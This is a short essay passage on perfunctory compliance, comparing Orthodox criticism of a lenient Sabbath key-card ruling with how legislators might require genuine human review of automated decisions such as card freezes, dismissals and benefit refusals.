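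How widely people use an empty form also matters. The Forward's *Does Rabbinic Key Card Ruling Mean Shabbat Has ‘Lost the Fight’* reports Orthodox criticism of a lenient ruling on electronic key cards. The commentator Katz wrote that earlier scholars had made allowances for the old, the sick and others whom the rules unduly burdened, and had rightly judged that the Sabbath would survive an elevator or even a microphone. He feared that the new ruling went too far. Another critic, Linzer, said that rabbis should never allow the use of an electrical device "across the board and in all circumstances".

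Legislators could draw a similar line for sign-off. A bank that freezes a card within seconds of a suspected theft has no time for a careful review, and the customer can have the freeze lifted with a phone call. An officer who approves such freezes in batches does little harm. Dismissals and benefit refusals are much harder to undo and can usually wait a few minutes, so there is far less excuse for approving them unread.
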